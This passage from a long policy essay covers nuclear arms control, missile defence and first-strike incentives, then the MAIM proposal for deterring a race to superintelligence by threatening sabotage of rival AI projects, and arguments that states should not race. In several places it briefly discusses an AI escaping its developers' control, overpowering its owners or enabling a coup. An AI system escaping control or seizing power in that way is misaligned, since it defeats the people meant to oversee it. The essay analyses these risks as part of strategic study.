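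Since then no treaty has limited the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but any such deal would have expired in August. Some older arrangements to reduce the danger of misunderstanding have survived. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the hotlines still worked and that Russia would keep its agreements on ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises (Kunitsyna, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*).

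Russian officials have since sent mixed messages about new talks. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, quoted the Kremlin's spokesman in September calling for long expert negotiations. Three weeks later Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming the dialogue, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 sentence about nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. China has always rejected three-way negotiations on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. TRT World gives an estimate of about 600 Chinese warheads, with about 100 added each year. Croucher (2026),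 in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the nuclear pledge as a recycled vow. In 1985 the sentence began a negotiation in which both sides gave up weapons, but it has a poor record on its own. Russia signed it in January 2022 with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council and invaded Ukraine the next month.

### Cheating, rearmament and trust

Critics of common security expect states to cheat. Their best example is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for about two decades. A critic quoted by RFE/RL similarly argued that the United States should not have kept to New START's limits without demanding that inspections resume.

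The history of the INF Treaty suggests that inspections help. They ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American intelligence believed that Russia began secretly developing the banned missile a few years later. But the amount of cheating that matters depends on how many weapons remain. If each side has 1,550 deployed warheads, 50 hidden ones add about 3 percent to an arsenal, which is too little to matter, but if both sides are supposed to have none, they make the cheating state the only nuclear power. The case for deep cuts is therefore much easier to make than the case for zero, since inspectors do not need to find every weapon.

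Schelling also warned in a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, that abolition would not remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb. He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans to rearm quickly and to attack each other's nuclear facilities before anyone could finish. In this "nervous world", as he called it, each country would fear in a crisis that the others had already started rearming, and the first to get a few weapons could use them or threaten to.

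Schell's factories would not remove this fear. Suppose two disarmed states can each rebuild a weapon in 180 days. One starts in secret, and the other notices 30 days later and starts too. The first then has a bomb 30 days before the second. If both prepare so well that they need only 14 days, the gap is still 30 days, and the cheater now finishes before the other notices. As long as both states can rebuild equally fast, only quicker detection can close the gap.

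Schell's plan does offer some protection during those 30 days. A cheater with a handful of bombs could not destroy every factory in a large country, so it would still have to expect retaliation later, and even a mediocre defence might stop some of its missiles. Schelling's nervous world should also be compared with the present one, where an American or Russian president might have a few minutes to judge a warning of attack. Abolition would probably make a nuclear war smaller and slower to start. It is much less clear that abolition would make nuclear war rarer, because every serious crisis would tempt countries to rearm.

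Abolition could also make conventional war more likely, because leaders who no longer feared losing their cities might take risks they now avoid. Whether this would outweigh the benefits depends on the size of each risk. If abolition raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 60 million people, roughly the toll of the Second World War, from 0.2 to 1 percent, it would add 480,000 expected deaths a year. If it also removed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion, it would prevent 2 million expected deaths a year. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that abolition could save lives overall even if it made conventional war considerably more likely. However, the two risks are linked, because major powers would be most likely to rebuild their nuclear weapons during a long war with each other.

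The last main objection is that arms control works only between states that already trust each other, and such states hardly need it. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, notes that Russia tried to use New START as leverage to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The Palme Commission had warned against this kind of linkage.

Still, the superpowers reached some of their most important agreements while deeply distrusting each other. President Nixon signed the first limits on long-range missiles in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after he had ordered the mining of the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to take the other's word. The two governments needed an interest in the deal and a way to check it. Trust would matter far more for abolishing nuclear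 weapons, because a state would be staking its existence on the inspectors having missed nothing.

### From Brennan's mockery to Golden Dome

Donald Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, looked for safety in defences instead of agreements. Around 1970 he added "mutual" to McNamara's term "assured destruction" to get the initials MAD, because he thought the policy was mad. He objected that the United States was deliberately leaving its own people exposed so that its rival would feel secure. He thought a government's first duty was to save its citizens' lives, and that the ability to kill the other side's citizens was a poor substitute. Later supporters of missile defence called the aim of saving citizens' lives "assured survival".

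Soviet leaders had thought much the same. When McNamara told Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that Soviet missile defences would only force the United States to build more missiles, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and aggression immoral. But McNamara's prediction was sound, and the prospect of Soviet defences was one reason the United States put several warheads on each missile. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors at two sites. Two years later they reduced the limit to 100 interceptors at one site.

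Reagan revived Brennan's aim in March 1983, in the speech that launched what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but admitted that a rival could see defences combined with offensive weapons as preparation for aggression. He later offered to share the technology. His adviser Paul Nitze set three conditions for deploying a system. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding missiles to overcome them. Congress provided about 30 billion dollars over a decade, but the programme never put a weapon into orbit.

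The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and deployed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea. In January 2025 Trump ordered a far more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost 175 billion dollars and take three years. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, now puts the cost at 185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated 1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could do what Trump had ordered. The office had no detailed plans from the Pentagon, which may intend to build something smaller or to pay for parts of it from other budgets.

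Interceptors in space account for most of the difference. They have to hit a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, so they must orbit low, where the thin air drags them down after about five years. A satellite in low orbit also spends most of its time out of reach of the launch site. According to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), the budget office estimated that it would take 7,800 satellites to engage just ten missiles launched at almost the same time. At 22 million dollars per satellite, that is about 17 billion dollars for every missile engaged, not counting replacements. An intercontinental missile costs far less, so the space layer fails Nitze's test by a wide margin. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, add that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

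The Pentagon aims to have a first Golden Dome capability by the summer of 2028 and to finish the system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Congress provided nearly 25 billion dollars for the programme in 2025. Its deputy director said in November 2026 that the command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", though few details are public.

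Golden Dome's funding for later years is uncertain. The program has depended on reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority approve spending without votes from the other party. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, so reconciliation will probably be unavailable from January. Senate appropriators have proposed adding 9.4 billion dollars to the 398 million that the Pentagon requested through the normal budget, and they want an independent cost estimate. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senator Angus King had concluded from the cost estimates that covering the whole country was "not in the cards", and had asked who would be left out.

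### How an imperfect shield can reward striking first

The usual idea of what counts as defensive can mislead when applied to nuclear weapons. A shield over cities kills nobody, but it may take away a rival's power to retaliate. A submarine missile that can destroy a city but is too inaccurate to hit a silo leaves that power intact, because it cannot disarm the rival.

Suppose state A has a shield that stops 90 percent of warheads, and state B has 1,500 warheads. Suppose also that A could destroy all but 100 of them in a surprise attack. The table shows how many warheads would land on A.

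| | B fires first, with 1,500 warheads | B retaliates with the 100 it has left |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1,500 | 100 |
| 90 percent shield | 150 | 10 |
| 99 percent shield | 15 | 1 |

Without a shield, A faces ruin whether it strikes first or waits, so it has little reason to strike. With the 90 percent shield, waiting could still mean 150 nuclear explosions, which would destroy A as a functioning country. Striking first would reduce that to ten. Ten would be the worst disaster in A's history, but in a crisis where war seemed certain, some of A's leaders might prefer it to 150. B knows it could land 150 warheads by firing first and only ten by waiting, so it also has a reason to fire early, even if A doesn't intend to attack. The shield would therefore make each side more dangerous to the other in a crisis.

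Assuming that a shield always stops 90 percent of warheads understates the problem. Suppose A has 1,500 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of hitting. Against a full attack of 1,500 warheads, A can fire one interceptor at each, and about 150 warheads get through. Against 100 surviving warheads, it can fire three at each. If the interceptors' misses are independent, only one warhead in a thousand gets past all three, so probably none of the 100 would land. A shield therefore works best against the weakened retaliation that follows a first strike. Decoys could undermine this advantage, because whatever fools one interceptor may fool the next two as well.

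According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the Congressional Budget Office's model system could fully engage an attack by a regional power or a small attack by Russia or China, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it. The office noted that this might encourage adversaries to launch large attacks, even while the system deterred smaller ones.

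The example depends heavily on A being able to destroy 1,400 of B's 1,500 warheads. Neither the United States nor Russia can do that to the other while missile submarines stay hidden at sea. The number of B's warheads that land in retaliation is

$$N \times s \times (1-k)$$

where $N$ is the size of B's arsenal, $s$ the share that survives a first strike and $k$ the share that the shield stops. In the example this gives 10. If B believes it needs to land 50 to deter an attack, it could expand its arsenal to 7,500 warheads. It could also keep the 1,500 it has and put more of them on submarines or mobile launchers, so that 500 survive instead of 100. The second response makes a surprise attack less attractive without making a war more destructive.

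States have mostly responded to missile defences by building weapons that can evade them or by building more weapons. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising. China's nuclear expansion began years before Golden Dome, so the system cannot have caused the expansion, but it gives Beijing a reason to continue.

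### Whether good defences would be better

Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) that even if both superpowers had perfect defences, the world might be more dangerous than under MAD.

Glaser's main reason was that such a balance would be fragile. Under MAD, if each side could land 1,000 warheads in retaliation and one found a way to stop 50 of them, it would still face 950, and nothing important would change. But if both sides had perfect shields and one found a way to get 50 warheads through, it could destroy the other's main cities without fear of retaliation. Every small improvement in offensive weapons would matter enormously, so each side would work hard to find one and would suspect the other of having already done so. Schelling found nearly the same weakness in abolition, because when neither side can hurt the other with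 nuclear weapons, whoever first regains the ability to do so gains a great deal. Glaser also thought that superpowers would be more likely to fight a conventional war if they no longer feared nuclear retaliation.

Supporters of missile defence reply that even a partial shield makes an attacker less sure that its plan will work. An attacker that wants to destroy 400 missile silos must hit nearly all of them, and if it can't tell which of its warheads will get through, it may decide not to try. This is a good argument for defending silos and command posts, but a weaker one for a shield over cities, which doesn't protect the weapons needed to retaliate.

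Supporters of missile defence can also fairly claim that a shield would help against launches that threats cannot prevent, such as one made by accident, without authority, or by a leader who expects to die anyway. A system that could not stop 1,500 warheads might still save a city from one or two. For anyone who puts survival first and expects people to make mistakes, this is the best reason to build defences, and the American interceptors in Alaska and California already serve this purpose to some extent. It supports a small system, which Russia's arsenal could easily overcome, so Russia would have little reason to fear for its ability to retaliate. China would have more reason to worry because it has fewer warheads.

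The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence should also counter Russia and China because missile threats are becoming more numerous and more advanced. This comes close to Brennan's view that a government should protect its people from whoever can kill them. But defences don't make people safer if the rival's response leaves them in as much danger as before. As long as adding a missile is much cheaper than stopping one, a rival determined to keep its ability to retaliate can do so.

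That would change if the number of missiles were fixed by agreement. Suppose both sides cut their arsenals to 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, where at least half would survive a first strike. With shields that stop 90 percent of warheads, about ten would land on a state that waited and about five on a state that struck first. Striking first would bring little advantage, and the shields would guard against a few hidden weapons, as Schell intended. The transition would be dangerous, because a shield that would be safe when each side has 100 warheads can look like preparation for a first strike when each has 1,500. Reagan and Gorbachev failed to settle this problem at Reykjavik, where Reagan wanted the shield as insurance for a world without missiles and Gorbachev feared its effect while missiles remained.

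## Deterring a race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Glaser feared a world in which a small technical advance could let one superpower destroy the other without fear of retaliation. Some strategists think superintelligence could be such an advance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing to build it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

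### Why states would sabotage a rival's project

A state that watches a rival build superintelligence faces two dangers. The rival may lose control of the system, which may then harm everyone, or it may keep control of a system that is better than any human at science and engineering, and use it to develop new weapons faster than others can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues think either outcome would threaten the watching state's survival, so a powerful state would disable the project without waiting to see which would happen. A rival that expects this has less reason to start.

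A state could feel threatened even by a rival with no bad intentions. Hendrycks later replied to his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre. They argued that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

The fear of domination depends on a large gap in capability, because two states with equally good AI cannot easily dominate each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think a gap would most likely open through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for a rival to close.

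Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, were less sure. Their article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* pointed out that AI might keep improving without a sudden jump, that a rival could steal the leader's model, and that well-protected nuclear forces might still deter the leader. A supporter of MAIM replied in a comment that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage.

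### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks, and physically attacking data centres only if milder measures failed. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the saboteur see whether it needs to go further.

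Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They think states will be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and they propose ways to make this less dangerous. Rivals would discuss which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. Rivals could take some of these steps without a treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

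### A threat to prevent instead of punish

MAIM resembles MAD in name more than in structure.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| When it comes | After the harm | Before the harm |
| What the responding state must know | That an attack has happened, and who launched it | How far the rival's research has advanced |

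Sabotage comes before the harm, so it avoids the problem of pointless retaliation that troubled Kavka and Gauthier. A state that sabotages a project in time may save itself, and therefore has a reason to carry out its threat.

However, the rival is still unharmed at that point and can retaliate. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's project will lead to the state's subjugation. It values subjugation at −500 and nuclear war at −1,000, so doing nothing is worth −150. If sabotage were certain to stop the project, the state should accept up to a 15 percent risk of causing a nuclear war. If sabotage had only an even chance of working, the limit would be about 8 percent. A rival that can convincingly threaten a higher risk of war may therefore deter the sabotage.

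Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD work, including clear red lines, visible attacks, and retaliation that is very likely to succeed. They argued that AI lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this list applies to deterrence by retaliation, whereas MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the saboteur would never be identified. This answers some of the objections, but a saboteur still has to see the project in time and be able to stop it, and Wildeford and Delaney doubted both.

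### How likely sabotage has to be

Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, and giving up the project would be worth nothing. Sabotage would end the project and cost the state 40 in ruined equipment and wasted effort. If $p$ is the chance that rivals succeed in sabotaging it, the state can expect

$$100(1-p) - 40p$$

from going ahead. This is negative only if $p$ is above 100/140, or about 71 percent. If success is worth $V$ and sabotage costs $C$, the threat deters the project only if

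$$p > \frac{V}{V+C}$$

If success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 96 percent to deter the state, because the state could gain far more than it could lose. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation was enough because the attacker stood to lose a hundred times more than it could gain.

The jackpot objection to MAIM is that the more a state thinks superintelligence is worth, the closer to certain sabotage has to be to deter it, and some leaders may think the prize is almost unlimited. The objection is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who themselves expect states to resort to sabotage because the stakes are so high. David Abecassis made a similar point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He doubted that the threat of delay would deter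 a highly motivated state that believed its existence was at stake.

Abecassis also noted that leaders are often averse to risk. They may reject a project with a 90 percent chance of an expensive failure, even if the average payoff looks good. A saboteur could also increase the loss from failure. If the state stood to lose 1,000 from sabotage, the threshold for a prize of 1,000 would fall from 96 to 50 percent. But the loss of an AI project alone is unlikely to be that large, so rivals would have to threaten the state's other assets as well. That would turn MAIM into a threat of punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

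The threshold is higher still if a state expects to lose by giving up the race. In the first example, if it expects to lose 30 because its rival will then go ahead alone, the threshold rises from 71 to 93 percent. If it expects to lose more than 40, even certain sabotage will not deter it. MAIM therefore has to restrain both rivals at once.

### Seeing progress in time

A state has to know which projects to sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), described two mistakes it could make. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might miss a powerful new design and fail to act. Monitoring is hard because many laboratories work on advanced AI, often at several sites, and governments have strong reasons to hide or misrepresent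 their progress. Spying also makes rivals suspicious, since an agent who monitors a project may be stealing its secrets.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 projects, of which 20 are dangerous. If it identifies 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. It would also weaken deterrence, because a rival would have less reason to hold back if it might be sabotaged anyway.

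Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and security at most laboratories is lax. They want to add inspections and ways to verify where chips are.

Abecassis finds this circular because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He suggests that a state could avoid this problem by threatening other assets, though its rival would have reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think both sides would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. If so, they could agree to inspections out of shared interest, and the threat would serve mainly to enforce the agreement.

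### Where to draw the red line

AI research advances gradually, which makes a red line hard to draw. If a state automates a little more of its research every month, no single month gives its rival an obvious reason to attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have indicated that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how severe it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could clarify their red lines through regular talks. If the talks failed, they could use early, limited sabotage to show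 a state that it had crossed one.

The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a foreign government might not notice that a company had automated the last part of its research. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if they disagreed about how severe it had to be to justify retaliation.

Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years. Abecassis would still draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, partly because general progress makes dangerous abilities hard to isolate. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training. An earlier line would be easier to monitor but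 would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help states enforce earlier lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence.

### Delay may not be enough

In the example, sabotage ends the project. Abecassis thinks sabotage would more likely delay it, because developers can restart training from an earlier version of their model. He notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He also cites role-playing exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had yet to see sabotage stop either of them. He admits that the sample is small.

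If half the value of a project worth 100 survives sabotage, the state still gains 10 after paying the cost of 40, so even certain sabotage will not deter it. If success is worth 1,000, certain sabotage will not deter the state if more than 4 percent of the value survives.

Soon after the proposal appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival sabotage it, since it loses the programme either way. If the losses are exactly equal, $C$ is zero, and the state does better by going ahead unless sabotage is certain.

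Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If rivals tied their most severe threats to the riskiest methods, the state might choose safer ones. And if it continued despite repeated sabotage and refused inspections, others would have good evidence of its intentions. These benefits could be considerable, especially if researchers used the extra time to make AI safer. But they come from slowing a race, and rivals would have to carry out their threats repeatedly to get them.

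### The risk of war

A saboteur cannot be sure that its target will respond with restraint. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could increase their fear of nuclear war by committing in advance to massive retaliation, while protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

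Arnold describes how mutual fear might lead to war, since each side has a reason to attack first if it thinks the other will attack once superintelligence seems close. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Misread motives could add to the danger, because a government might not be able to tell whether such an attack was a limited warning about superintelligence or the start of a war.

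Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce them. They are right that critics should compare MAIM with an unmanaged race rather than with peace. But researchers disagree about how dangerous an unmanaged race would be. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) observe that estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary widely, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. A more orderly form of sabotage could save lives if states would otherwise attack each other's projects, but if states would probably leave those projects alone, MAIM could make attacks more likely by making them seem legitimate.

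Data centre security is another difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want rivals to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable. But laboratories must also protect their models from criminals and terrorists, and a rival may be unable to tell ordinary security from preparations to seek dominance.

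### Progress that attacks cannot reach

Software can improve without any change visible to satellites. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state that tracked only chips and data centres could miss a similar advance.

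Better software would also make sabotage less effective. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips, and developers halve that number every year. After four years, 6,250 chips would be enough, and many more buildings could hold them. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training across several sites, so that destroying one would not stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI still depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a good argument for now, but it would be less reassuring if advanced AI came to need much less hardware. The supporter who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised even if they no longer needed to.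 Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to help with inspections eventually. Arnold objects that this technology does not yet exist and may arrive too late.

### Whether governments would carry out the threat

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of working, which is the product of three probabilities. Delaney saw about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The result depends heavily on these rough judgements, since raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 percent and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. Even if MAIM took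 hold, Delaney thinks it would need good verification to last.

States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a regime based on threats of sabotage a possible default, cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will resort to sabotage when a rival's weapons programme frightens them enough. But sabotage did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and none of the targets could have destroyed the United States in return, as China or Russia could today.

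Support for MAIM among governments is hard to find. Early in 2026, Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition. According to Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026), China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That shows official concern, but it is far from a threat to attack American data centres.

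The idea has become less unusual among former officials. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a study in which Jacob Stokes, who served in the Obama administration, urged the United States to prepare for action against Chinese AI projects, including strikes on data centres. His proposal is not American policy, and according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French report on the study, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

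Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would itself make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Other researchers have proposed ways to make sabotage less useful. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience and defences against new AI-enabled weapons over racing or limiting progress. These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether AI projects should remain vulnerable. Protecting them makes a surprise attack less tempting, but also removes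 a way to stop a rival that breaks its promises.

### Survival as the aim and sabotage as the means

MAIM has more in common with survival-based frameworks than MAD does. Its supporters worry about an unintended disaster, and would count an AI escaping its developers' control as a failure whichever country built it. They also see the standoff as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can set up a more stable and verifiable system.

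But MAIM remains a form of deterrence, because states hold back out of fear that their rivals will attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think this fear is necessary, since rivals would probably not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Cooperation might develop later, once both sides have the means to enforce it.

Patell and Guest think states could reduce the fear directly. The United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI systems behave. They admit such a promise would be hard to believe if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power, because the temptation to break it might outweigh any penalty and a later government might have different aims. But a rival unsure about American capabilities and intentions might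 need only partial reassurance. In the earlier example, a state that saw a 30 percent chance of subjugation would accept up to a 15 percent risk of nuclear war to prevent it. If American restraint reduced the chance of subjugation to 10 percent, the state would accept at most a 5 percent risk of war.

Reassurance about American intentions would not help if the United States lost control of its AI. But losing control would endanger the United States too, so if its leaders thought it was likely, they would have a reason to stop even without a threat of sabotage.

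## The case that states seeking survival should not race to superintelligence

Supporters of a survival-based approach to AI argue that even a selfish state that distrusts its rivals should want to avoid a race to superintelligence, because a race endangers the winner too. They are mostly answering Americans who say the United States must build superintelligence before China does.

### Turning the argument for racing around

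Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, begin with two assumptions that advocates of racing make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should oppose the race, though they do not defend the assumptions themselves.

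The first assumption requires a sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, because a rival that could still destroy American cities would not be at America's mercy.

If the United States starts such a project and China accepts the same assumptions, China might risk a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, for the reasons that supporters of MAIM give. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but its buildings, electricity use, chip purchases and staff would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected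 to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety. The United States also gains no lead if China can steal its model, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of a state losing control of superintelligence is greater if the technology would give it a decisive advantage. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap in capability would also leave engineers little time to check whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control.

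Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control could end democracy in the country that built it. The company, project leader or security agency in charge would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. This weakens the claim that the United States must win to protect democracy. The argument has less force for China's leaders, who already hold concentrated power, though they could lose that power to whoever ran the system.

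Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

That figure is so low because, in the example, being left behind is only slightly worse than a race. If being left behind were worth −50 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 86 percent sure of its rival's restraint. If a race were also worth −40, because it would probably end in disaster too, the figure would fall to 56 percent. The argument therefore depends on how much worse being left behind is than a race, and advocates of racing think it is far worse.

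Katzke and Futerman admit that a state might still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is about to build it and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that puts national survival first will go ahead, even though it is risking everyone's lives. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent, the same government should stop.

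### Doubts about domination

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the winner could get far enough ahead to dominate. Each advance may need much more computing power than the last, while followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal its model. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture. An intelligence recursion could open a wide gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no state would have the advantage.

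Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the race in steps. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Being left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
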